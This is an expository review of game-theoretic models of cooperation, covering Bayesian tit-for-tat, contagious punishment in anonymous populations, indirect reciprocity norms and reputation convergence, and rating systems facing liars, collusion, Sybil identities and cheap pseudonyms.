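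Patra and colleagues simulated games of 700 rounds against 2,601 reactive rules. They found that, at δ = 0.99, treating Bayesian tit-for-tat as a coin-flipper accurately predicted which reactive rules were stable. Let r be the benefit of help divided by its cost, so r is 3 in the helping game. A patient player that helps a reactive partner in a fraction x of rounds earns

rq + x[r(p − q) − 1]

per round, in units of the cost. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls p − q the partner's degree of reciprocity. If r(p − q) is above 1, helping the partner more than pays for itself.

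A coin-flipper has x = 1/2. Two followers of the same reactive rule help each other more than half the time if p + q is above 1, and less than half the time if it is below 1. A reactive rule is therefore stable against Bayesian tit-for-tat if it is helpful and its followers reward help enough, or if it is unhelpful and its followers don't reward help enough.

In the simulations with patient players, Bayesian tit-for-tat coexisted with players that always help, although this approximation implies that it should keep them out. The two coexisted because Bayesian players don't cooperate very well with each other. Each starts by helping with probability 0.5. If both help, each infers (1, 1) and they continue to help, but if both refuse, each infers (0, 0) and they continue to refuse. Patra and colleagues estimate that Bayesian players get on average only half of what full cooperation would bring,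 or 1 per round instead of 2 when r = 3.

By the same estimate, a constant refuser earns r/4 per round against a Bayesian player. If r is above 2, this is less than the (r − 1)/2 that each of two Bayesian players earns when they are paired, so an established population of patient Bayesian players can resist constant refusers. However, a lone Bayesian player cannot invade a population of constant refusers, because it loses payoff whenever it helps one of them.

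### Acting less or more generously than the estimate

The less generous version resists more reactive rules than Bayesian tit-for-tat does when r is 2. At that ratio, a patient player gains from helping only if p − q is above 0.5, which is true of one in eight possible rules. Against the rest, it earns more by helping less. The less generous version also gives up relatively little when it meets its own kind, because mutual help earns each player only 1 more per round than mutual refusal.

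At r = 10, about two in five rules make helping worthwhile, and a round of mutual help is worth 9, while refusing still saves only 1. Patient players who are less generous lose so much when they meet one another that they dominate only a small set of reactive rules. More generous players now do better, especially against partners with a high p and a low q, who return help but rarely forgive a refusal. With such partners, somebody has to help first to restart cooperation. When r is only 2, most reactive rules can exploit the more generous player.

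Patra and colleagues also compare payoffs when a Bayesian player meets a reactive one. Less generous players earn more than their partners across most of the range of rules, and more generous players do so less often. But earning more than a partner can be a poor measure of success, because a player who always refuses to cooperate never earns less than its partner, yet gets nothing when its partner always refuses too.

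### When refusals damage the environment

In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), the players' actions change how valuable help is. The recipient gains ten times what the helper gives up in a rich state, but only two times in a poor state. Any refusal in the rich state moves the players to the poor one. The Bayesian player now estimates four probabilities, a p and a q for each state.

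When both players had to help in the poor state to restore the rich one, Bayesian tit-for-tat outcompeted 10 of the 16 rules that never randomise. It outcompeted 8 when help from one player was enough, and 9 when the rich state returned whatever the players did. In all three cases, it resisted players who always refused to help.

To test whether Bayesian tit-for-tat increases cooperation, Patra and colleagues began with 100 players who always refused to help and introduced one mutant strategy at a time. Populations became much more cooperative when Bayesian tit-for-tat was available, but the gain was small in the case where help from one player restored the rich state and only one mutant in nine was Bayesian. In that case, a rule that helped only after a refusal in the rich state remained common.

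Patra and colleagues deliberately excluded every rule that always helped or played tit-for-tat in the rich state. The experiment therefore shows that Bayesian tit-for-tat can bring cooperation to a population with few other sources of it, but not that it would do better than ordinary reciprocity. The researchers also warn that players who always help can invade Bayesian tit-for-tat, and that players who never help can then invade them. This danger depends partly on how the game begins. In the main simulations, even players who "always" help choose at random in the first round. When such rules began with their usual first action, they never completely displaced Bayesian tit-for-tat, though in one version of the game the Bayesian player could not apply Bayes' rule to four of them because they took actions it had given zero probability.

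### Selection and selfish choice

A Reciprocator's help is true cooperation, even in the last round. Selection favours Reciprocators because agents with their preferences earn more over a lifetime in the simulations. Guttman's reciprocators survive in a similar way. But an agent that could choose selfishly in every round would keep the good reputation and drop its concern for its partner as soon as doing so benefited it. The simulations exclude this because an agent can only copy an existing type or switch to another on the list.

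Bayesian tit-for-tat is not the best choice for a selfish player. If r is 3 and a patient player has learned that its partner follows (0.8, 0.3), it would earn 1.4 per round by always helping. Copying the partner's rule would earn 1.2, because two players who follow that rule help each other 60 per cent of the time. A selfish player would therefore help more often than one using Bayesian tit-for-tat. With a partner that follows (0.5, 0.3), never helping earns 0.9 and copying earns 0.75, so a selfish player would stop helping.

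A partner that changes its behavior can also deceive the Bayesian player. Suppose the partner helps for 100 rounds and then refuses for ever. During those 100 rounds the Bayesian player always helps, so it sees how the partner responds to help but not to refusal, and its most probable value of q remains 1. If c in the update formula is the probability with which the player actually helped, each new refusal counts as evidence about p alone. The player uses its estimate of q to respond to a refusal, so it keeps helping for ever and never tests that estimate. The partner then gains r in every round. Neither of the studies by Patra and colleagues tests such a partner, since every opponent follows a fixed reactive rule or is another Bayesian player.

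## Large populations where partners change every round

When agents meet a new partner every round, an agent whose partner refuses to cooperate rarely gets a chance to retaliate. Other agents have to respond instead, and they will do so only if they learn of the refusal and gain by responding.

### Contagion

Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs in every round to play the helping game. They cannot recognise one another, and each sees only what its own partners do. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. Agents help until a partner refuses to help them, and from then on they refuse everyone.

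Refusal then spreads through the population. If one agent starts refusing in round 1, its partner joins it in round 2, and the number of refusers roughly doubles in each of the next few rounds. On average, about 15 agents have refused or met a refusal by the end of round 4, 49 by the end of round 6 and 93 by the end of round 8. The first refuser earns nearly 3 per round at first, but almost nothing after round 8. By this rough calculation, it does better by always helping if δ is above about 0.84, compared with 1/3 for two agents who meet in every round.

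The threat works only if the victims carry it out. An agent that has just been refused saves 1 by refusing its next partner, but that partner then starts refusing others, so the agent loses the benefits of cooperation sooner. A very patient agent might therefore prefer to keep helping. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) presents contagious punishments that do not require excessive patience, tolerate small amounts of noise and keep payoffs nearly efficient. The severity of these punishments depends on the discount factor.

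Contagion also relies on the punishing action always being the more profitable one in the current round, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2010) shows how contagion can fail in a game with many sellers and many buyers, where payoffs are like those in the earlier seller example. A buyer whose seller cuts corners will probably next meet a different seller who still works honestly. The buyer does best to trust that seller, so the punishment never spreads. Deb and González-Díaz restore cooperation by adding two opening phases. In the first, sellers work honestly although they would gain by cutting corners. In the second, buyers keep trusting sellers who openly cut corners. Contagious punishment of an early offence starts only after the offender's own phase is over.

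### A few agents that always refuse

A single agent that always refuses to cooperate would set off Kandori's contagion in round 1. Ellison acknowledged this weakness and thought it fairly implausible that a large population would contain no such agent. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no strategy avoids this problem in a large anonymous population.

Suppose each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a commitment type that always refuses to help. If an opportunist also refused in every round, the others would behave as if the population contained one more committed refuser. Having 101 committed refusers is almost as likely as having 100, so the switch would hardly change how the others behave over the whole game, but it would raise the opportunist's payoff by 1 each time it would otherwise have helped. In equilibrium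 the opportunist cannot gain by switching, so it must rarely help in the first place.

To state the limit, scale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so that refusing gains c = 1/4. Let Δ be the most that one extra refuser can change the probability of any event concerning the number of refusers. When types are independent, Δ is simply the probability of the likeliest number of committed refusers among the other agents. Opportunists help in at most a share

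(1 + c)Δ/c = 5Δ

of rounds, with later rounds discounted.

| Population | Δ | Most that opportunists can help |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 63 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 20 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 2 per cent |

Patience does not change these limits. Better information about past actions does not change them either, provided payoffs remain anonymous, meaning that they depend only on an agent's own action and on how many others take each action. Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast this with the patient seller, who eventually changes what buyers do by imitating a commitment type. In a large population, one more agent refusing to cooperate changes almost nothing, so the option of imitating a commitment type rules out cooperation.

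The theorem needs some uncertainty about the number of committed refusers. If everyone knew there were exactly 100, agents could in principle detect an extra one, and the limit would rule nothing out. The theorem also fails if agents recognise their partners before acting, because each pair can then play its own grim trigger and a committed refuser prevents cooperation only in its own pairs. But two given agents out of 100 meet only once in 99 rounds on average, which raises the δ required for cooperation to 99/101, or about 0.98. With 10,000 agents, the required δ is 0.9998.

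Cooperation can also fail when agents recognize each other. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that voluntary contributions to a public good are impossible in large populations if some agents never contribute, even when contributors can receive individual monetary rewards.

### Counting refusals

If agents carry records, a new partner can respond to how they treated earlier partners. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, study records that depend only on an agent's own actions. In the simplest version, the record counts the agent's refusals and occasionally miscounts an act of help as a refusal. Agents with fewer than K recorded refusals are in good standing and help each other. If either partner has K or more, both refuse. Agents eventually die, and newcomers with clean records replace them.

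If K is too low, mistakes eventually put nearly all long-lived agents in bad standing, but if it is too high, an agent with a clean record can refuse to cooperate many times without consequence.

In the helping game, however, no value of K works. An agent is supposed to refuse partners in bad standing, but that refusal goes on its record like any other. Helping protects the record equally well with any partner, and refusing saves exactly 1 whatever the partner does. So if protecting the record makes it worthwhile to help a good partner, it is also worthwhile to help a bad one, and at best the agent is indifferent between helping and refusing.

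Clark and colleagues find that these records can sustain cooperation if refusing benefits an agent considerably more when the partner also refuses than when the partner helps. With payoffs of 2 for mutual help and 3 for refusing a helper, an agent that helps a refuser must lose more than 2, instead of the usual 1. If it loses 5, up to 71 per cent of agents can be in good standing when lives are long and mistakes are rare. Animals that mob a predator face payoffs of this kind, because mobbing is far more dangerous for an animal that does it alone.

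The long-run share of cooperators may also depend on the population's initial records. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, agents live for five rounds on average and 2 per cent of helpful acts are recorded as refusals. With K = 1, the share settles at the same level from any starting point. With K = 2, it has three possible steady levels, and it approaches the highest if the initial records are good enough and the lowest if they are bad enough.

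Records can support many more actions if they also take account of what the partner did. For example, a rule could leave a refusal off the record if the partner also refused. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), Clark and colleagues prove that such records can support any action that leaves agents strictly better off than the least they could be forced to accept.

### A single mark

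*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) uses the smallest possible record of this second kind. Each agent plays once when young, with an old partner, and once when old, with a young partner. An agent that refuses to help a partner who helps it receives a mark, which its next partner sees. Honest agents help unmarked partners and refuse to help marked ones. They never receive a mark themselves, because the marked partners they refuse also refuse to help them.

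The rest are opportunists. Two agents that help each other get 1 each, and two that refuse each other get 0. If one helps and the other refuses, the refuser gets b and the helper loses ℓ. The loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1 and varies between agents, and each agent knows only its own. Halving the payoffs of the helping game gives b = 1.5 and ℓ = 0.5.

An old opportunist always refuses. A young one that meets an unmarked old partner must weigh two possibilities. Let h be the probability that this partner is honest, and q the probability that an unmarked agent will receive help in old age. The young opportunist helps if

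h(1 − b + bq) ≥ (1 − h)ℓ.

Helping an honest partner gives up b − 1 now but preserves help worth bq later. Helping an opportunist only loses ℓ, since refusing someone who refuses does not harm the agent's reputation.

At b = 1.5, no young opportunist helps if at most a third of agents are honest, and all of them help if at least half are. If 40 per cent are honest, young opportunists with ℓ below about 0.41 help. An unmarked old partner is then honest with probability 0.47, slightly above the prior of 0.40, because some opportunists have marks.

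A larger temptation can produce a tipping point. With b = 3 and 60 per cent of agents honest, there is an equilibrium in which every young opportunist helps and another in which none does. If agents expect more than about 24 per cent of young opportunists to help, their best responses lead towards the first equilibrium; otherwise, they lead towards the second. With 55 per cent honest, the tipping point rises to 45 per cent. Having more honest agents therefore makes widespread cooperation easier to reach, but doesn't change either stable outcome.

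Even when every young opportunist helps, opportunists cooperate only until cheating pays, and they refuse to help once they are old. With 60 per cent of agents honest, two in five acts of help by the young therefore go to partners who exploit them. Nobody has a mark in this equilibrium, so an unmarked record reveals nothing about an agent's type.

Forgiveness weakens the incentive further. At b = 1.5 with 60 per cent of agents honest, all young opportunists help only if fewer than about 22 per cent of marks disappear before the next meeting, and none help if every mark disappears.

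### Judging a refusal

Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a good reputation in order to keep a good reputation themselves. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes it as relying on a group's collective memory, whereas direct reciprocity relies on each agent's memory of its own partners. In the usual model, a donor decides whether to help a recipient, and observers then judge the donor good or bad using an assessment rule, also called a social norm.

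*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) compares five such rules. Under all five, someone who helps a good recipient gets a good reputation, and someone who refuses gets a bad one. The rules differ when the recipient is bad. Suppose Bob has a bad reputation, and Alice must decide whether to help him.

| Rule | Alice helps Bob | Alice refuses Bob |
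|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Staying | No change | No change |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |

Scoring has the same defect as Clark and colleagues' simple records, since Alice damages her own reputation by refusing to help someone who deserves to be refused. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once agents make mistakes, such as failing to help when they meant to. According to the same review, Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight rules, the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable despite such mistakes.

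Under shunning, Alice gets a bad reputation merely for meeting Bob, whereas stern judging clearly requires her to refuse him. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that stern judging emerged when natural selection acted on groups as well as individuals, and attributed its success partly to its lack of ambiguity.

### Where reputations settle

Models of indirect reciprocity usually assume that reputations settle quickly, while agents slowly change their strategies by copying those who earn more. Morsky and colleagues checked whether reputations settle when strategies stay fixed. In their model, a share x of agents always try to help, a share y always refuse, and a share z are discriminators, who try to help recipients they consider good and refuse the others.

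Agents make two kinds of mistake. One that means to help fails with probability e₁, and an observer reaches the opposite verdict from the one it intended with probability e. An agent that means to help a good recipient therefore receives a good verdict with probability

ε = (1 − e₁)(1 − e) + e₁e.

Suppose first that reputations are public, so everyone shares the same opinion of each agent, and that observers use stern judging. If a share g of the population is good, the next verdict is good with probability

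- εg + (1 − ε)(1 − g) for a constant helper;
- eg + (1 − e)(1 − g) for a constant refuser;
- εg + (1 − e)(1 − g) for a discriminator, who tries to help the good and refuses the bad.

With both error rates at 0.05, ε is 0.905. Let 20 per cent of agents be constant helpers, 20 per cent constant refusers and 60 per cent discriminators. Averaging the three expressions with these weights, and subtracting the present share, gives the rate at which g changes:

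dg/dt = 0.734g + 0.779(1 − g) − g = 0.779 − 1.045g.

This is zero only at g = 0.779/1.045, or about 0.75. g rises when it is below that value and falls when it is above, so it approaches the same value from any starting point. Even if everyone begins with a bad reputation, g comes within 0.01 of its final value after about four verdicts per agent.

Reputations also distinguish the types quite well here. Discriminators have a good reputation 92 per cent of the time, constant helpers 70 per cent and constant refusers 28 per cent. Constant helpers have a good reputation less often than discriminators because helping a bad recipient counts as bad under stern judging.

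When each observer forms its own opinion, a discriminator may refuse to cooperate with someone it considers bad but the observer considers good. Morsky and colleagues therefore also track how often two agents both consider a third good. Under stern judging with these private opinions, the only equilibrium gives every type a good reputation exactly half the time, regardless of the error rates or the mix of strategies.

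This severely undermines cooperation. The table gives payoffs in the same population if each agent has one chance to help and one to receive help per round, with the usual cost of 1 and benefit of 3.

| Type | Good opinions, public | Payoff, public | Good opinions, private | Payoff, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant helper | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Constant refuser | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.43 |
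| Discriminator | 0.92 | 1.43 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Reputations converge whether they are public or private. Discriminators earn the most when reputations are public. When reputations are private, they no longer depend on conduct, so everyone receives the same amount of help. Agents who never help others then earn the most, and agents who copy success will stop helping too.

Morsky and colleagues prove that each of the five rules has a single stable equilibrium, whether assessment is public or private. Solving their equations for the same population and error rates shows that these equilibria differ.

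| Rule | Good opinions, public | Good opinions, private | Highest earners, public | Highest earners, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.45 | 0.45 | Constant helpers | Constant helpers |
| Shunning | 0.16 | 0.06 | Discriminators | Constant refusers |
| Staying | 0.73 | 0.60 | Discriminators | Constant helpers, narrowly |
| Simple standing | 0.78 | 0.71 | Discriminators | Discriminators |
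| Stern judging | 0.75 | 0.50 | Discriminators | Constant refusers |

The strategy that earns the most may change as the mix of strategies changes. Under scoring, constant helpers replace discriminators, and eventually nobody is left to punish players who refuse to help. Morsky and colleagues note that scoring leads to a population that only defects.

The proof examines what happens near each equilibrium. Staying has a second equilibrium where everyone is bad, because observers under this rule never revise their opinion of a donor who meets a bad recipient. This equilibrium is unstable, and a few good agents are enough to move the population away from it. For the other rules with public reputations, the equations are as simple as the one above, so reputations converge from any starting point. With private opinions, the equations contain products of unknown quantities, and the proof shows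 that reputations return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. That alone does not rule out lasting cycles farther from the equilibrium.

The model's population is also infinite, and its rules use at most the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Morsky and colleagues mention unpublished work in which rules that also use the donor's previous reputation have two stable equilibria, and reputations may never settle if observers judge a donor on several actions.

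### How opinions drift apart

Private stern judging fails because a disagreement about one agent turns into disagreements about others. Suppose Alice helps Bob and two observers watch. One thinks Bob is good, so he approves of Alice. The other once misjudged Bob and thinks he is bad, so he condemns her. If Alice had refused to help, they would still have disagreed about her, with their verdicts reversed. They will then disagree about the next agent who helps or refuses Alice.

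If each observer misjudges 5 per cent of actions, exactly one of the two does so 9.5 per cent of the time. Let d be the share of agents about whom they disagree. After a further round of verdicts on everyone, it becomes

0.905d + 0.095(1 − d) = 0.095 + 0.81d.

Starting from complete agreement, disagreement d rises to 10 per cent, then 17 per cent, and eventually 50 per cent, the same as if two observers judged by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes slow the rise, but the final level is still 50 per cent even at an error rate of one in a thousand.

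In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied indirect reciprocity when information is incomplete and agents make mistakes. According to IST Austria, where four of the five researchers worked, strategies that had succeeded in earlier models no longer led to sustained cooperation under these conditions, and most did not evolve at all.

Private assessment does less harm under simple standing, a more tolerant rule. Both observers approve when Alice helps Bob, whatever they think of him, so a disagreement about Bob can make them disagree about Alice only when she refuses. As a result, private assessment lowers the share of good opinions only from 0.78 to 0.71 in the example. Constant refusers also benefit from the tolerance, since they are judged good 31 per cent of the time, but discriminators still earn slightly more.

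*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explores graded opinions as another remedy. If observers keep a score for Bob instead of judging him simply good or bad, one misjudged action may move his score by a point without changing whether anyone helps him.

Gossip can bring opinions back together. Suppose the two observers compare notes about a fifth of agents after each round of verdicts, and settle on a common opinion of each. The disagreement that remains is the solution of

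d = 0.8(0.095 + 0.81d),

or about 22 per cent. If they discuss half of all agents, it falls to 8 per cent. But observers can agree on a false opinion as easily as a true one. As *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* points out, the amount of cooperation that reputation can maintain depends on how truthful the gossip is.

### Observers who allow for mistakes

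Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, propose a remedy that requires no communication. In their model, observers know how often agents fail to help by accident and how often observers misperceive an action. They use Bayes' rule to combine these error rates with a prior belief about how common good agents are, and then decide whether a donor is good.

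Under simple standing, anything a donor does to a bad recipient counts as good. An observer who reasons about errors and intentions therefore never condemns such a donor by mistake, while an ordinary observer in the convergence model sometimes does.

A simplified example shows how the same reasoning can either support cooperation or weaken it. Suppose the recipient is good, and both error rates are again 0.05. A donor that means to help appears to help with probability 0.905, and one that means to refuse appears to help with probability 0.05. Observers consider the donor good with a probability equal to their posterior that it meant to help, and the donor's next partner tries to help it with that same probability.

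The last column of the table shows how much intending to help raises a donor's chance of a good reputation. Since helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, a patient opportunist gains by helping only if this increase is above 1/3.

| Prior that a donor means to help | Posterior after apparent help | Posterior after apparent refusal | Improvement from meaning to help |
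|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observers, who trust what they see | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.002 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

At a prior of 0.9, donors who mean to help have a good reputation 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent under ordinary observers, so fewer of them are penalized for an accident. But donors who always refuse have a good reputation half the time instead of 5 per cent. An opportunist still gains by helping, though much less.

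Once the prior exceeds about 0.94, refusing becomes more profitable than helping, because observers explain away most refusals as accidents. Optimistic observers can therefore undermine cooperation even if many agents are refusing. Observers who expect almost everyone to refuse treat an act of help as a probable misperception, so an agent gains too little reputation from helping to cover the cost.

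The difficulty is greater if observers must give a verdict and choose the more probable one. With these error rates, observers whose prior that a donor is good exceeds 10/11 will call every donor good, whatever they have seen. Private observers would then agree about everyone, and an agent that never helped would receive as much help as one that always did.

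## Rating systems when reports can be false

In models of indirect reciprocity, observers judge actions they have seen, even if they sometimes misperceive them. A buyer on an online marketplace usually has only the ratings that earlier buyers left, and some of those buyers may have lied. The operator of a rating system therefore has to estimate an agent's conduct from unreliable reports. If the system is also meant to produce cooperation, the agent must lose more from a bad rating than it gains by cheating.

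### The beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, propose a simple estimate. If an agent has r good ratings and s bad ones, its score is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

This score is the forecast the Bayesian player made in the earlier learning example when it considered every rate of help equally likely. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes the observer's posterior over possible rates. A new agent starts with a score of 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail also rescale the score to run from −1 to 1, allow a rating to be partly good and partly bad, and suggest giving more weight to ratings of expensive transactions.

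Suppose an agent earns 40 good ratings and then cheats once. Its score falls from 41/42 to 41/43, or from about 0.98 to 0.95. An observer who believed that honest agents never slip would conclude from the same event that the agent is an opportunist.

The formula reacts so mildly because it models conduct as tosses of a biased coin, and one failure in 41 is weak evidence about the coin's bias. This model is reasonable if failures are caused by something like an unreliable courier, but not if an opportunist chooses when to fail.

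### When a cheat pays

To see what the agent could gain, suppose each buyer pays V times the seller's score in advance, and the seller saves c by cheating. A seller with n ratings so far can be honest or cheat in the next sale. Either way it will have n + 1 ratings afterwards, but if it cheats, one fewer of them will be good. After m more ratings have arrived, including this one, its score is lower by 1/(n + m + 2). Cheating therefore pays if

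c > V × [δ/(n + 3) + δ²/(n + 4) + δ³/(n + 5) + …].

The table shows the right-hand side, which is what the seller loses in later sales.

| Ratings so far | Loss at δ = 0.9 | Loss at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2V | 3.2V |
| 10 | 0.47V | 1.8V |
| 40 | 0.18V | 1.0V |
| 400 | 0.022V | 0.20V |

The loss depends on the seller's total number of ratings, not on how many are good, so it keeps shrinking even after the seller starts to cheat. With V = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the seller's best plan is to be honest in its first 18 sales and cheat in every later one. A more patient seller still ends up cheating, but later. At δ = 0.99, it starts after a little over 200 sales. Unlike buyers in the models of a patient seller, buyers who rely on the beta score don't work out what an opportunist would do. After 18 honest sales, they give a probability of 0.95 to good conduct just when the seller is certain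 to cheat.

Discounting old ratings can change this. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of all earlier ratings by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, whenever a new one arrives. At λ = 0.9, the weights never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect record gives a score of at most 11/12, or 0.92. A cheat after a long clean record lowers it to 0.83, and the seller's total loss is

δV / [(1 − δλ)(1/(1 − λ) + 2)],

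which is 0.39V at δ = 0.9, however long the record. With V = 3, this is 1.18. That exceeds the saving of 1, so the seller now stays honest.

Forgetting old ratings too quickly spoils the effect. If only the latest rating counts (λ = 0), the loss falls to 0.3V and the same seller cheats every time. At δ = 0.9, the loss peaks at about 0.46V when λ is near 0.75.

### Testing a score against an agent that wants to beat it

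The beta score is usually the same for everyone who consults it. Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt (2002), in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation*, separate what an agent learns from its own encounters from what it hears from others. They define trust as one agent's expectation about another's future behavior, based on the history of their encounters. Reputation is the perception that an agent's past actions create, and it depends on which group of agents one asks. Learning how far a partner will reciprocate is then an estimation problem.

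An agent's estimate from its own experience can differ widely from one based on other agents' reports. Under the beta formula, an agent whose partner has treated it well in eight of ten encounters expects good treatment with probability 0.75. If the agents it asks report good treatment in only 40 of 100 encounters, the formula gives about 0.40. Pooling the counts gives 0.44, which is sensible if the partner treats everyone alike but misleading if it favours old acquaintances.

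Mui and colleagues expect a better reputation to increase trust, which should lead others to reciprocate. Reciprocating should then improve reputations further, and a fall in reputation, trust or reciprocation should reduce the other two. They base this on evidence that people learn norms of reciprocity instead of reasoning backwards from the last round.

Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, put an opportunist at the centre of their tests instead. They pair it, as the target of the ratings, with a rater who follows the rules of the system. They then calculate how the target's present reputation leads to its next one. A good system should satisfy four conditions:

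- agents that would treat others better get better reputations (monotonicity);
- reputations become accurate even if the rater's initial belief was wrong (accuracy);
- they settle after few interactions (convergence);
- in the long run, they do not depend on what the rater first believed (unambiguity).

The beta score satisfies the last condition when the target's rate of good behavior is fixed. A rater who begins with the equivalent of 100 bad ratings will eventually agree with one who begins with none, but convergence can be slow. After 40 good ratings, the first rater's score for the target is 0.29, and the second's is 0.98.

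The score can also be slow to reflect a change in conduct. An agent with 40 good ratings must cheat 41 times in a row before its score drops below 0.5. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, seven times is enough, even after a long clean record. In Jøsang and Ismail's examples, forgetting makes scores settle sooner but at less extreme values, so they separate good agents from bad ones less clearly.

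Hazard and Singh found that systems varied widely in which conditions they satisfied. A mechanism proposed by Hazard and by Smith and desJardins did best when the only problem was the temptation to cheat, which its designers had considered. It adapted less easily to a continuous range of behavior. The results depend on the payoffs, which have to be specified in full. Raters are honest unless the system's rules require them to lie.

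### Liars, rings and crowds of false identities

Suppose instead that a fraction x of raters always report the opposite of what happened. With enough ratings, an agent that always delivers gets a score of about 1 − x, and one that never delivers gets about x. If x is below one half, the ranking is still correct, though the false reports bring the scores closer together. If x is above one half, the ranking reverses and the worst agents get the highest scores.

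Colluders don't need a majority of the market, because they can concentrate on a few agents. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising one another. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Weighting ratings by transaction value would have made the honest sales count for less if they were small, but it could have made the mutual praise more effective if the men had also reported large fictitious sales.

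Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to discount each rating according to the rater's own reputation. If the rater has r good ratings and s bad ones, a single good rating from it counts as

2r / [3(s + 2) + 2r]

of a full rating. This is close to 1 for a rater with 1,000 good ratings and no bad ones, 0.63 for one with five, and zero for one with none. A crowd of newly created identities therefore cannot raise anybody's score.

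But in a Sybil attack, where one agent controls many identities, the attacker can first build a reputation for each identity. Suppose each of 100 identities makes one honest sale to an established buyer and gets a good rating for it. A good rating from each identity then counts as 0.25 of a full rating. If all 100 give a new agent a good rating, those ratings count as 25 full ones, enough to give the new agent a score of 0.96. The discount also assumes that an agent that sells honestly will rate honestly, but an attacker can easily sell honestly and rate dishonestly.

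*AgentValve* (2026) describes a different defence, based on who trusts whom, in which each link between agents has a limited capacity for trust. An attacker can create any number of identities and claim unlimited capacity among them, but this doesn't increase the capacity that honest agents extend to the group. The number of false identities therefore doesn't matter, although the attacker can still try to deceive the honest agents at the group's boundary.

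### Paying raters for the truth

The operator of a rating system often cannot check whether a buyer's report is true, but it can compare the report with another buyer's. Peer prediction pays each rater according to how well their report predicts another buyer's report about the same seller.

Suppose half of all sellers are good and satisfy a buyer with probability 0.8, while the rest do so with probability 0.4. Two buyers, Alice and Bob, deal with the same seller. If Alice is satisfied, the seller is good with probability 2/3 by Bayes' rule, so Bob will be satisfied with probability 0.67. If Alice is not satisfied, Bob will be satisfied with probability 0.50. The operator makes the same calculation from Alice's report and pays her the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to Bob's actual report, plus a constant that keeps the payment positive. The table leaves out the constant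 and assumes that Bob tells the truth.

| Alice's experience | Expected payment for reporting "good" | Expected payment for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.637 | −0.693 |
| Bad | −0.752 | −0.693 |

Alice does best to tell the truth in either case. Her loss from lying is the relative entropy between the correct forecast and the one her lie implies, the same measure Gossner used for buyers' errors. The loss here is small, just under 0.06, so if a seller offered her a bribe worth 1 for a false report, the operator would have to multiply the payments by about 18 to make her refuse it.

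Truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but not the only one. If Bob always reports "good", Alice's best reply is to report "good" too, whatever happened to her. Each then gets −0.405, compared with an average of −0.659 when both tell the truth, so the raters prefer the equilibrium in which their reports contain no information. In another equilibrium, both always report "bad", though they get less. The operator must also know how often good and bad sellers satisfy their buyers. If Alice and Bob are two identities of the same agent, that agent can easily coordinate their reports.

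### The price of a new name

Even truthful ratings have little effect on an agent that can discard them. A beta system gives every newcomer a score of 0.5, so an agent with a lower score gains by registering again under a new identity. Jøsang and Ismail assume that some form of authentication prevents this.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) ask how much cooperation is possible when new names are free. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players help, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 2. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is behind it.

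If names are permanent, players can help everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. This fails when players can change names at will, because an offender can return as a newcomer. A threat to end all cooperation after any refusal to help would be as fragile as Kandori's contagion.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers pay their dues. Newcomers help veterans, and veterans refuse to help newcomers with some probability q. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and loses 2 if the veteran refuses. A veteran meets a newcomer with probability α and gains 1 by refusing. In a large population, a newcomer therefore expects q(2 − α) less than a veteran. Refusing another veteran gains a player 1, and the player remains in the game to suffer the consequences with probability 1 − α. Changing names doesn't pay if

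(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

With α = 0.1, veterans must refuse newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. Each refusal lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the veteran's by only 1, so the average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. If turnover doubles to α = 0.2, the average falls to 0.89.
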